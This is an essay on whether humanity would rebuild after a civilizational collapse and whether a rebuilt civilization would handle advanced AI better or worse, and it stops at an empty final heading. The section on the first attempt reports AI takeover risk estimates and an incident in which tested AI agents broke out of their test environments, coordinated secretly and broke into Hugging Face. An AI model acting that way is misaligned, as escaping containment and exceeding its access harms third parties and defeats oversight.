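# Would civilization recover from collapse and handle AI better the second time?

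## Whether humanity would survive a collapse and rebuild

Civilizational collapse is the worldwide loss of the systems that industrial society runs on (food, water, power, government), with some people left alive. A large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might cause it. Researchers who study threats to humanity's long-term future ask whether the survivors' descendants would regain roughly today's level of technology, and whether a rebuilt civilization would handle the development of advanced AI better or worse than ours. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the researcher Luisa Rodriguez have done much of the work on rebuilding, which they call recovery. The term refers only to technology, so a society could recover fully and still have far worse laws and values than the one it replaced.

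A collapse could come before or after the AI transition, the period in which a civilization develops AI that far exceeds human abilities and either keeps or loses control of it. A collapse beforehand would cut short our first attempt at the transition and leave the rebuilt civilization to make a second. People who had already come through the transition safely could also be forced to repeat it if civilization collapsed afterward. MacAskill calls the extra danger from that repetition Sisyphus risk. He calls a catastrophe that sets technology back at least 100 years a catastrophic setback. Researchers who study recovery mostly imagine a collapse before the transition, with survivors who inherit the libraries and scrap metal of the present-day world.

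In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but not a collapse from which it does recover, however many people die. The distinction goes back to Ord's teacher Derek Parfit, who, according to The New York Review of Books, compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between these wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, because humanity's whole future depends on the surviving one percent. That reasoning holds only if the survivors rebuild. The forum post *irrecoverable collapse* challenges this assumption, arguing that if neither population nor technology ever recovers, most of the future Parfit had in mind is lost anyway.

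Ord thinks civilization would probably recover. The blog post *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) reprints a passage in which he observes that the great bubonic plagues killed 25 to 50 percent of people in the regions they struck, and that civilization there faltered and then recovered. He adds that several isolated peoples built civilizations independently, and that survivors would have domesticated crops and metal from ruined cities. The plagues are weak evidence about the worst cases, though, because they left buildings and tools intact and struck societies where most people already knew how to farm.

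### Direct extinction

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) worked through the worst cases in more detail, asking whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems stopping at once for more than six months. She set aside how likely such a collapse is.

| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
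|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate (a pandemic) | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, a nuclear winter and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

These are extreme starting points. Rodriguez had earlier studied nuclear war at the research organization Rethink Priorities. In 2019 she estimated that an all-out war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people, a figure cited in the end notes to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* (2022).

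Rodriguez's argument relies on a "grace period", when survivors could live on supermarket stock, grain reserves and siphoned petrol while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. The term comes from *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization by the scientist Lewis Dartnell. The more survivors there were, the sooner supplies would run out. Rodriguez estimated that they would last several months to a year if billions of people survived, and up to a decade or more if hundreds of millions did. If only 800,000 survived, the supplies would spoil before they ran out. She called her sources for these estimates particularly poor, and in an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said the survivors of a catastrophe that killed half the population would have only a week or two of food. The discrepancy affects how many people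 would starve much more than whether anyone would survive.

Rodriguez doubted that civilization would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died, but if society did collapse, she expected fighting over supplies to cut the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. One commenter on her study strongly disagreed, arguing that half the people would need half the food and could keep the better half of the farmland and power plants running. The commenter added that the Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another commenter answered that in a pandemic that lethal, frightened workers would probably stay away from critical industries, and that the military could not replace them.

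People used to shops and taps might not be able to feed themselves after a collapse. Rodriguez took seriously the record of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, died because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and she expected at least a tenth of them to keep the land and tools they need. She also checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the knowledge the explorers had lacked. The farmers are the better argument, because people who have only read about hunting seals may not be able to do it.

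If 90 percent of people were dead and soot filled the sky, survival would depend mostly on location. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius and the Southern by 5 to 10, so farming remains possible in places such as New Zealand and Australia. The cold lasts ten years at most. She also estimated, by crude scaling from a 1983 study, that fallout from present arsenals would make up to 7.5 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal, which could kill enormous numbers of people without reaching everyone.

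If 99.99 percent of people died, the survivors might also be too scattered to breed. The minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, is somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people. Rodriguez calculated that survivors in bands of ten would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another band, and those in bands of a hundred an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She thought it extremely likely that some bands would meet within a generation, unless fear of infection kept thousands of them apart that long. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, without counting damage to climate or infrastructure.

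To show how pessimistic one must be to expect extinction, Rodriguez used a toy calculation. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each group's fate is independent. If the same 800 groups were divided into 80 regions, and all the groups in a region survived or died out together, the chance of extinction would be 0.99^80, or 45 percent. With 8 regions it would be 92 percent, and if all the groups shared a single fate, 99 percent. Rodriguez gets the same 45 and 92 percent by assuming fewer, larger groups, but rejects those figures because she cannot believe that a group of 100,000 or a million people would be so likely to die out. That objection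 is reasonable for large groups, but it does not address small groups that suffer the same failed harvests.

She acknowledges this weakness. Distance and broken transport would make the surviving groups' fates more independent, but a nuclear winter or a shared psychological shock would link them, and the stronger the link, the more her figures understate the danger. Uncertainty about the groups' chance of dying out also links their fates. If the true chance were 99.99 percent for every group, all 800 would die out 92 percent of the time, so even a one-in-ten suspicion that things are that bad puts the risk of extinction near 9 percent. The calculation is good evidence that local bad luck would not wipe out humanity, but it cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of a cause that reaches everywhere.

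### The way back to industry

People could survive for a very long time and never rebuild. Rodriguez considers that possibility in a draft on technological stagnation, which she wrote between October 2019 and April 2020. When she posted it in 2022, she warned that it was incomplete, no longer reflected her views and was probably wrong in substantial ways.

The draft assumes that civilization falls all the way back to hunting and gathering. Rodriguez expected farming to return within years, because it arose separately in several regions once the climate settled after the last ice age. She expected industry to take longer, and treated the right conditions for it as arriving at random, after 10,000 years on average, or 90,000 if Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident. She then adjusted for what survivors would inherit, multiplying the speed of recovery by 0.5 to 1.5 for natural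 resources and leftover goods, 1.1 to 2 for knowledge in books, 1.1 to 3 for faster population growth, 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and norms, and 0.9 to 1 for any revulsion against technology. Together, these make recovery 3 to 90 times as fast. That shortens the 10,000-year wait to 100 to 3,700 years, her best guess, and the 90,000-year wait to 1,000 to 33,000 years, her pessimistic guess.

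Over such spans an asteroid or a supervolcano might end the story first. Rodriguez took from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) the estimate that natural causes have less than about a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year, which they inferred from how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. Her published odds match a race between two random events. If recovery takes T years on average, the chance that it comes before a natural extinction is

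870,000 / (870,000 + T).

If the pessimistic wait of 90,000 years is sped up threefold, to 30,000 years, humanity has a 96.7 percent chance of surviving it. If a wait of 10,000 years is sped up ninetyfold, to 111 years, the chance is 99.99 percent. Rounded, these are the ends of her range of 97 to 99.99 percent.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. The multiplier for institutions and norms is the largest, and Rodriguez called her view of it very speculative. Without it, the lowest figure drops from 97 to about 84 percent. She also tried a much stricter limit on natural extinction, 1 in 14,000 a year, which uses only the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*. With that limit, the odds of recovery range from 32 to 99 percent.

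The formula also has no term for human-made dangers, such as a second war fought with leftover weapons, though one commenter on the 2020 study thought survivors might regain access to such weapons before they regained law or a stable balance of power. It gives small, weakened populations the same extinction rate as a genus that had spread over several continents. It also assumes that the chance of industrializing is the same every year, which makes recovery certain if people survive long enough and rules out a society that could never industrialize.

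Some readers thought the draft was too pessimistic, and others thought it was too optimistic. One estimated that the whole recovery would take around 200 years, because people who know aircraft are possible and have diagrams of them will work hard to build some. In the 2021 interview, Rodriguez's best guess was still that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest, but when she posted the draft, she wrote that she now thought stagnation was somewhat more likely than it implied, mainly because of extreme and long-lasting climate change.

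MacAskill expresses about as much confidence in recovery as the draft does, and has put the chance at well over 95 percent even if 99.9 percent of people die. In his book's chapter on collapse, summarized in a video transcript by A Happier World, he points out that 99 percent mortality would still leave some 80 million people. That is about as many as lived in 2500 BC, and the survivors would have machines and books that nobody had then.

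This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. The Forethought Foundation, a research institute that MacAskill led, funded both of Rodriguez's pieces. MacAskill advised her on the project and Dartnell supervised her. In August 2022 MacAskill tweeted that he knew of only one other detailed treatment of recovery, an essay by Dartnell. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, where Rodriguez later worked, also thinks humanity would probably pull through, but it warns in *Civilisation resilience* that so little research exists that "this could all be mistaken".

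### Objections to the optimistic view

Dartnell's essay, *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), gives the best-known reason to doubt that survivors could rebuild, which is that we have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. Dartnell asks whether anyone would have kept developing the first, inefficient steam engines without cheap coal, and whether a society could develop the internal combustion engine without building steam engines first. Making steel, brick and cement also takes intense heat, which he sees few good ways to produce without burning something.

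Dartnell himself says that the fuel need not be a fossil fuel. Rodriguez notes that charcoal burns hotter than coal and that trees grow back. Some countries also began industrializing without much coal. MacAskill's end notes mention Argentina and Brazil, which relied at first on hydropower, oil and gas, though they could buy machinery from countries that had used coal. The stronger reply is that plenty of coal remains near the surface. In 2018 one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. By the figures in MacAskill's end notes, the world's surface reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than was in all the fossil fuel that humanity burned between 1800 and 1980.

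There is probably enough coal left for one more industrial revolution, so long as people stop digging it up. MacAskill expects recovery unless we have used up the fossil fuels, and he counts this as an extra reason to leave coal in the ground. More expensive fuel might not only slow recovery but keep the society poor indefinitely. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft pointed out that this would happen if growth never outpaced population, because each gain in output would go into feeding more people.

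A related doubt is that farming began independently many times, but industry only once. *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022), on the history blog ACOUP, explains this largely by how connected the world was in the 1700s. Steam power spread from Britain before anyone else had time to invent it independently. Rodriguez makes the same argument, and adds that some historians see near misses in ancient Rome and in Song-dynasty China, where iron output grew rapidly in the eleventh century. This removes most of the evidence that industry is rare, but it doesn't show that industry is easy to develop. MacAskill concedes in the end notes that the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were nowhere near industrial technology. He relies instead on survivors knowing what to build. The doubt also overlaps with the one about coal, because ACOUP describes the industrial revolution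 as a move to entirely new sources of energy, and a world short of fuel would lack what made Britain's case special.

After the warming that changed Rodriguez's mind, temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If the heat made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity could be stuck for millennia. MacAskill doubts that warming would bring down civilization in the first place. He argues, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), that temperate regions would suffer less than the tropics and that frozen land would open up further north. He adds in his end notes that even 15 degrees of warming would not push North America, Europe or China past the temperatures that kill the major food crops. But crops that survive the heat can still yield less, and he is thinking mostly of societies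 rich enough to adapt. His argument only partly answers Rodriguez's concern, which is about people who have hand tools and no weather forecasts. They could still farm, but in fewer places and probably with worse harvests.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised a broader difficulty in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). Nobody understands well what drives scientific and economic progress, so nobody can be sure that it would restart after a severe enough interruption. The disagreement among the scholars Rodriguez consulted supports him. Some credit Britain's industrial revolution to growing markets, others to abundant resources, and others to a rare mix of institutions and culture, and she admits that one example is not enough to show who is right.

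The usual argument for recovery is that survivors would be copying technology, not discovering it. A commenter on the draft suggested that poor countries that quickly caught up with rich ones are a better guide than a re-run of history. But those countries could buy working machines and send students abroad, while survivors would have only the remains. Artifacts are not always enough. According to Rodriguez, people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. She responds that we have left instructions as well as ruins. Of the world's 2.6 million libraries, she counts about 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Those books seem to me the best single reason for optimism, though they would help less with skills that people learn only by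 practice.

The population might also stay small after a collapse. Rodriguez noted in the 2021 interview that at the fastest growth rate on record, 2.2 percent a year, humanity would recover from a 90 percent loss in about a century. But *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report by a researcher at the charity research group CEARCH, argues that people would probably keep their preference for small families, so a world that reindustrialized quickly would settle at a much lower population. It could still have today's technology, and so count as recovered, but it would have fewer people to find a way out of long-term decline.

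A civilization that rebuilt might collapse again before it reached advanced AI. MacAskill shows in the end notes how one collapse should raise our estimate of the risk of another. Suppose we are 90 percent confident that the chance of collapse in the century after reaching our level of technology is 1 percent, and 10 percent confident that it is 40 percent. The overall risk is then about 5 percent. If a collapse happens, our confidence in the 40 percent figure should rise to 82 percent, which puts the risk of a further collapse after recovery at about 33 percent. MacAskill says that more realistic starting assumptions would give a smaller increase.

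Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher whose conversations with Rodriguez informed her draft, holds a view close to Ord's and MacAskill's. In a comment on the video by A Happier World, he summarized his chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, as arguing that extinction and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

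## The case that a second attempt at AI would go worse

Belfield's point about ethical and political systems matters here because whoever is in charge when AI arrives will decide how fast to build it and how much danger to accept. Several writers expect those people to do a worse job after a collapse than we would. Some of their reasons concern the damage a collapse would do. Another is that our civilization may have been lucky, and a new one would probably be less so.

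### War and arms races

Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main aim is to reduce suffering, set out an early version of the case in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He notes that most catastrophes would leave survivors. In a 2008 survey he cites, the median respondent put the chance of nuclear wars killing more than a billion people at 10 percent, and the chance of their killing everyone at 1 percent. He expects the survivors of such a disaster to be more likely to fight one another.

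War leads governments to spend heavily on technology and take risks to get it first, and hostility makes agreements harder to reach. Tomasik's evidence is mostly about nuclear weapons. The United States put more than 130,000 people to work on the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed during the Cold War. India's program grew out of its conflict with China, and Pakistan's out of its 1971 war with India. Tomasik expected countries to race for AI in the same way, because whoever builds it first could take over the world, and he doubted that any military would leave it under private control for long. He thought the outcome of such a race might be 10 percent or 1,000 percent worse than that of a slow, cautious approach, a range too wide to show much more than which outcome he thought was worse.

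The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only the wars that led to a bomb and leaves out the many that led to nothing similar. Timing is a bigger problem for Tomasik's argument, which works best for a disaster that leaves hostile countries with working computer industries. After a full collapse, nobody could race to build AI for decades at least, so the hostility would have to outlast the rebuilding. It might, since Tomasik points out that wars tend to cause more wars. He also thinks conflict would push survivors to regain technology whether or not they regained democracy. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that people who recovered well enough to colonize space would have had to learn to cooperate. Tomasik replied that they might keep order through authoritarian rule or through loyalty only to their own group.

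An AI race is also already under way, led by private companies, and Tomasik acknowledged that fierce market competition could be dangerous too. Racing would therefore make a second attempt worse only if past wars made its developers more reckless than commercial and national rivalry makes today's.

In July 2015 Tomasik added a note saying he no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks other than AI. He had come to think that some of those risks, such as engineered diseases, had a real chance of killing everyone, and people who care only about reducing suffering may not mind a future with nobody in it. His change of mind about whether survival is good did not affect his account of how war leads to reckless races.

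### Less careful builders

In his essay for GiveWell, Beckstead questioned whether progress would restart. One of his worries was that, if it did, people might make "irrevocable technological mistakes". His leading example was misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. He thought the risk would be much higher if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built the technology, in a violent world, for an authoritarian government.

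He described several ways a catastrophe could produce that world. Good science depends on skills that researchers pass to their students in person, and relatively few places are strong in it. A disaster that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades or end scientific culture altogether. Democracy, tolerance and low levels of violence are also recent, and nobody knows quite what sustains them, so the same disaster might leave authoritarian states with far more relative power. If wars between states became common again, governments would put more effort into weapons. Beckstead noted that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons program during the Cold War, a comparatively peaceful period.

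This argument works only if technical skill recovers faster than caution, because scientists who can build an AI that far exceeds human abilities cannot be much less capable than ours, and less capable scientists would presumably take longer to build one. Skill could plausibly recover faster after a collapse, because survivors could copy much technology from books and ruins, while habits such as open criticism and independent review are harder to copy. But Beckstead did not show that this would happen. In the comments he said only that he saw no clear reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than it slowed social progress.

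Colin Rust, one of Beckstead's readers, raised the Black Death as a case that points the other way. Historians usually say it improved life for the peasants who survived it in Western Europe. Labour was scarce, so wages rose, and serfdom had nearly disappeared there before the population recovered. Beckstead answered that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries and so could not have interrupted it. That is a fair reason not to be reassured by the plague. But it is still an example of a catastrophe that left a society freer, and Beckstead's essay gives no historical example of the loss of open institutions that he fears.

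### Whether today's world is unusually good

A rebuilt civilization might have worse institutions than ours even if the collapse did no lasting damage to anyone's character. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that the amount of democracy in the world today seems to depend a good deal on chance, and is "higher than we should expect given a reroll of history". This is an argument from regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because they were partly due to luck.

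How far a rebuilt civilization would fall back toward the average depends on how much it inherits from ours. Suppose our institutions score 80 on some scale and the average rerun of history would score 50. If half of our advantage survives the collapse, the rebuilt civilization's expected score would be 65. If none survives, it would be 50.

The argument's claim about the average is its weakest part, because we have seen only one history. People in most cultures have probably thought their own values unusually good, and MacAskill acknowledged in December 2025 that there are obvious reasons for bias here and that he did not find the case very strong. The argument also needs a further step to connect democracy to AI. The passage in *Better Futures* is about how good the future would be if humanity survives, and a less democratic world would not necessarily be worse at keeping control of AI.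 Tomasik mentions a minority view that authoritarian governments could enforce safeguards more easily.

OscarD (2026) challenged both MacAskill and Beckstead in a March forum post, *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* He imagined that a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a nuclear war, and that the nuclear winter cuts the world's population to under a billion. He argued first that democracies would survive such a war unusually well, because the places likely to suffer least are Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa. These places are far from the likely targets and have mild ocean climates or food to spare. OscarD got this list partly by asking AI models, but it agrees with a study he quotes and with the climate models that Rodriguez used.

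This is a good answer to the claim that a catastrophe would destroy democracies in particular, at least for nuclear war, but a pandemic would not necessarily spare the same countries. Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and South Africa also have fewer than 200 million people between them, so if several hundred million people survived, most could easily live under other governments. OscarD replies that the number of democracies matters less than whether the first societies to reindustrialize are democratic. He thinks they probably would be, citing *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that institutions open to many people support long-run growth.

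That book supports his argument less than he suggests. According to a summary that Tomasik quotes, Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a small ruling group can also produce growth while an economy is far from the technological frontier. Survivors working from our books would be in that position for most of their recovery. Tomasik also points to China as a country that became technologically advanced without democracy. The growth argument might still apply near the end, when the rebuilt society had to invent things we never had, but by then an authoritarian state could have a long lead.

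OscarD also tried to estimate how often democracy arises independently. He had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score each one for how democratic it was and how much it had learned from earlier democracies, then quickly checked the borderline cases himself. He counted about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. He concluded that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

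The arithmetic roughly supports him. Four in 74 is 5.4 percent, and if each of 36 societies had that chance, the probability of at least one democracy would be

1 − (1 − 0.054)^36 ≈ 0.86, or 86 percent.

But the 74 civilizations were not independent of one another, so the true rate could be quite different. OscarD calls the evidence weak and says it is messy to judge how democratic an ancient society was. The result also has limited bearing on AI. At a rate of 5.4 percent, about 34 of the 36 societies would not be democracies, and any of them might build AI first.

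Inherited democratic values are probably a better reason for optimism than the chance that people would invent them again. OscarD expects that if rebuilding took decades or centuries, people in places like Australia would remember democracy and want it back, though he doubts that this would last for thousands of years. Rodriguez's best guess for when industry would return covers both timescales. OscarD also suspects that groups whose members cooperate would outlast looters after the first few years. On balance, he expects values about as good as today's and a good chance that democracy returns. Yet he agrees with MacAskill that the rebuilt world would probably be less democratic than ours on average, so they differ mostly in their confidence and the size of the drop they expect.

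David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global catastrophes, responded to OscarD's optimism by arguing that eventual recovery might come too late. A damaged world could be more open to a global dictatorship that made itself permanent. Even a temporary decline in values could matter forever if advanced AI arrived during it, because people might build their values into the systems and so fix them in place. Good values would therefore have to return before AI does, and there might be little time for that if a society was copying its technology from books.

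### Which worlds catastrophes strike

A commenter on MacAskill's work on Sisyphus risk gave a reason to prefer the present civilization without assuming it is better than average. A powerful world government could probably prevent many global catastrophes, such as nuclear wars, so catastrophes should strike more often in worlds where power is spread among many countries. Those worlds are also more likely to be liberal, so anyone who prevents a catastrophe is more likely than chance would suggest to be saving a liberal world.

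Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all possible worlds are liberal and decentralized and half are centrally controlled. A catastrophe strikes 20 percent of the liberal worlds and 5 percent of the others, so 80 percent of the worlds it strikes were liberal beforehand. If each of those worlds rebuilds with the original 50 percent chance of being liberal, only 50 percent of them will be liberal afterward.

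Elsewhere in *Better Futures*, MacAskill makes nearly the opposite point, which he takes from the economist Philip Trammell. A world that needs saving from extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated, poorly directed and vulnerable in the long run. The same reasoning applies to a collapse. A world with many rival powers may be freer than one under central control, but it is also more likely to stumble into a nuclear war, and the same rivalries could lead it to rush AI development. Since collapse is more likely to strike decentralized worlds, there is reason to expect worse values afterward, but perhaps also better coordination. It is unclear which matters more for AI.

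Arguments of this kind are most useful to people who know nothing else about the world they are saving. We already know that ours is fairly liberal and badly coordinated, and we can watch how it is dealing with AI.

### How well the first attempt is going

MacAskill thinks society is on track to handle the risk of AI takeover unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. He therefore expects the risk to be higher in a second attempt. Beckstead was more optimistic in August 2015, when he guessed that civilization would be "reasonably well-prepared" for such dangers if it stayed on course. He added that a major change of course could raise the risk more than lower it.

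Whether he was right about that depends on how high the risk already is. If the first attempt has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a second can be at most 5 percentage points safer but up to 95 points more dangerous. If the first has a 50 percent chance, the second can be up to 50 points safer or 50 points more dangerous. MacAskill's claim depends less on the level of risk because it compares civilizations with each other. A civilization with a 50 percent chance of disaster would still be doing unusually well if the average one had a 70 percent chance.

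By late 2026, Beckstead's assumption of a low starting risk looked doubtful. That November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. A week later, he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also doubted that the current system of risk assessment and governance was mature enough to notice when things were going wrong and respond.

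These are one person's judgments, and there is no track record of AI takeovers to check them against. They deserve attention partly because Christiano used to be more hopeful. He had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC around the same time that a 10 percent risk of human extinction seemed a reasonable estimate.

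A break-in that July showed more concretely how AI companies were coping. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an entire intrusion, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's own technical report was in some ways more worrying. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

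The episode also supports MacAskill's side of the comparison. Hugging Face caught the intruders and told the public within days, an outside group investigated, and OpenAI published an account of its failures. The authoritarian government in Beckstead's example would probably have kept all this secret.

Some companies have also begun to accept limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The practical effect may be tiny, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. But the delay is evidence that a leading company can stop for a while without an accident forcing it to.

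Outside evaluators may matter more. In October, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organizations work inside the company, though it can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication. Open societies make such scrutiny easier, so these arrangements are some evidence that we have an advantage a rebuilt civilization might lack. But the companies agreed to them voluntarily, and they will reduce the risk only if the companies act on what the evaluators find. Before the July break-in, OpenAI had weeks of warning from its own systems and did not stop them.

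## The case that a second attempt would go better, or no worse

If AI companies in a fairly open and peaceful world can miss weeks of warnings, other people might do better. Beckstead considered this possibility in his GiveWell essay, which lists ways a catastrophe might improve humanity's prospects. He judged that the harms would outweigh these benefits, but admitted he would find this hard to justify formally.

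One item on his list is that modern progress may be bad overall because it has harmed the environment, animals and traditional cultures. Beckstead replied that progress has clearly done more good than harm, and that we could fix many of its problems with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. This complaint has little to do with AI, but the other items on his list, extra time and a useful warning, are directly relevant.

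### More time to prepare

A collapse might wreck factories and power grids but leave much of science and many social habits intact. The rebuilt civilization would then be more mature than ours by the time it could build advanced AI. Beckstead doubted that the extra decades to prepare would help much, because people rarely know long in advance what work a new technology will require or what others will leave undone. Most of that work gets easier as the technology comes closer. He thought the quality of the people and institutions in charge mattered more.

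In an August 2015 comment on the essay, Sören Mindermann pointed out that extra time might improve those people and institutions too. He cited *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the long run. If that trend resumed after a collapse, a few hundred more years might produce a much more cooperative world. Mindermann added that someone who expects AI to arrive before enough social progress has been made might even see a catastrophe as the only path to a good outcome. But he called it fairly optimistic to hope for several more centuries of rapid social progress.

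Beckstead accepted that a catastrophe might give institutions longer to improve, but he suspected that it would slow social progress as much as technological progress, in which case the extra time would not help.

Any advantage in a second attempt depends partly on how fast technology recovers relative to social progress. Suppose, for illustration, that a collapse sets technology back 150 years and social progress back 50. If both then advance at their old pace, the rebuilt civilization reaches advanced AI with 100 more years of social progress than we had. If survivors copy the technology from books and get there in 50 years, that advantage disappears. If they need only 30 years, they arrive with 20 years less social progress than we had.

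Copying could well be that fast near the end. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research institute Forethought, thinks a rebuilt society with good records might grow faster than ours did, because investors and scientists would know which technologies would succeed. They might put money into AI earlier. Putz thinks the extra wealth could make people less inclined to fight over what they have, but he also worries that AI progress could be even faster than it is today.

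In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik also found the overall effect of slower technological progress very unclear. It gives people longer to think about the dangers, but richer societies have more people free to think about them, better ways to monitor new technology and less social hostility.

Mindermann's argument is stronger now than in 2015, because the first attempt looks more dangerous than Beckstead expected. But governments and companies can gain time by deliberately slowing AI down, which is better than a collapse because it spares the researchers and institutions that are supposed to use that time. A collapse would be worth considering as a way to gain time only if every deliberate slowdown were bound to fail.

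### Whether survivors would be more careful

People who had lived through a catastrophe, or grown up in its aftermath, might take other dangers more seriously. Beckstead objected that people tend to apply the lessons of a disaster only to that type of disaster. People who want better defences against pandemics often cite the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, but the flu did much less to alert anyone to the danger of nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, the descendants of people who survived a nuclear war might fear nuclear weapons and still be careless with AI.

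MacAskill doubts that even the narrower lesson lasts. He does not think the 1918 flu, let alone the plagues of Emperor Justinian's time, left the world better prepared for Covid-19. But a commenter who posts as Simon bet that earlier pandemics had improved the response to Covid-19, and gave the speed of the vaccines as an example.

Nobody can observe how Covid-19 would have gone in a world with no earlier pandemics, so neither Simon nor Beckstead can prove the point. The vaccines drew on earlier outbreaks, mainly through research into SARS and MERS, two related diseases that had killed fewer than 2,000 people between them. Scientists may have learned more from these small, recent outbreaks, which left laboratories intact, than from the much larger 1918 flu pandemic. Even if Simon is right, the example shows that pandemics prepare people for another pandemic, as Beckstead would predict.

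Mindermann thought the flu was the wrong test because it did not result from countries failing to cooperate, whereas many other global catastrophes would. He expected a disaster with that cause to make people better at cooperating in general. Beckstead replied that failures to cooperate have probably helped cause many devastating wars, and that those wars do not seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

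Tomasik notes that countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another one, though he still thinks wars usually lead to more wars. He also mentions the 1954 Robbers Cave study, in which two hostile groups of campers came together once they faced problems that neither could solve alone. Because the campers cooperated while they still faced those problems, the study is better evidence that countries would cooperate to prevent a catastrophe than that the descendants of people who suffered one would cooperate.

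Survivors might also learn from the past without being frightened by it. One of MacAskill's commenters suggested that they could rebuild their institutions knowing how the old ones had failed, and without the entrenched incentives that keep bad arrangements in place today. That is a real advantage, but they would also be free to drop arrangements that had worked, and a new ruling group would soon have its own interests to protect.

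The argument that survivors would be more cautious is much stronger if AI helped cause the collapse. The legal scholar Peter Salib warns that if one country seemed about to build an AI loyal to itself and take control of the future, nuclear-armed rivals might attack first. MacAskill imagines AI systems trying to seize power and failing, but doing enormous damage. Survivors of either disaster would have a warning about AI in particular.

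The warning might still fade before anyone could build AI again. MacAskill also describes a world that bans advanced AI after some close calls and then slowly loses its industry as birth rates fall. Even there, he expects the population to recover eventually and face the same problem again. Our own civilization is already getting specific warnings about AI, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which do a tiny fraction of the harm a collapse would, though it may ignore them.

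### What survivors would know about AI

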